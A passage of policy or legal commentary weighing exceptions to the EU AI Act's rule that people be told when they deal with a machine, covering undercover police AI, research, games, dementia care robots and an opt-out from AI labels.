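The existing exceptions do not depend on whether the deceived person benefits. Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crimes, such as an AI undercover agent, unless the public uses them to report crimes. The AI Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so researchers can still test whether people can tell a machine from a human, subject to research ethics rules. Both exceptions are justified by a benefit to the public, and someone other than the operator sets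 limits. European law thus allows some concealment that harms the person deceived, since a suspect who confides in an undercover AI may end up in prison, but it makes no exception for concealment meant to benefit that person.

That seems defensible, because police and researchers often have no honest alternative, while a company that wants to help Ines usually has one. Fiction is also fairly easy to accommodate, because a game can tell players at the start that some characters are machines and then let those characters stay in role. Under the Commission's guidelines, though, the notice would have to leave players in no real doubt about which characters are machines.

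Walsh's example of carers is much harder. A person with dementia might find comfort in believing that a robot is a human visitor, and repeated reminders might upset them without helping them make any decision. The Commission, by contrast, asks for more reminders for vulnerable people, because they are easier to mislead. Both concerns are reasonable. The people who might gain most from an exception are also the least able to notice if someone abuses it, so a relative or doctor with no financial interest in the robot would have to decide whether to allow one and keep checking how it affects the person.

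Universal disclosure also rules out the scheme discussed earlier, in which tenants who want help overcoming their distrust can choose not to see labels. Lawmakers could allow this exception without anyone having to judge what is good for those tenants. But companies would then have a reason to pester everyone to switch labels off, as they already pester people to accept cookies. The law would therefore have to forbid companies from prompting or rewarding that choice.
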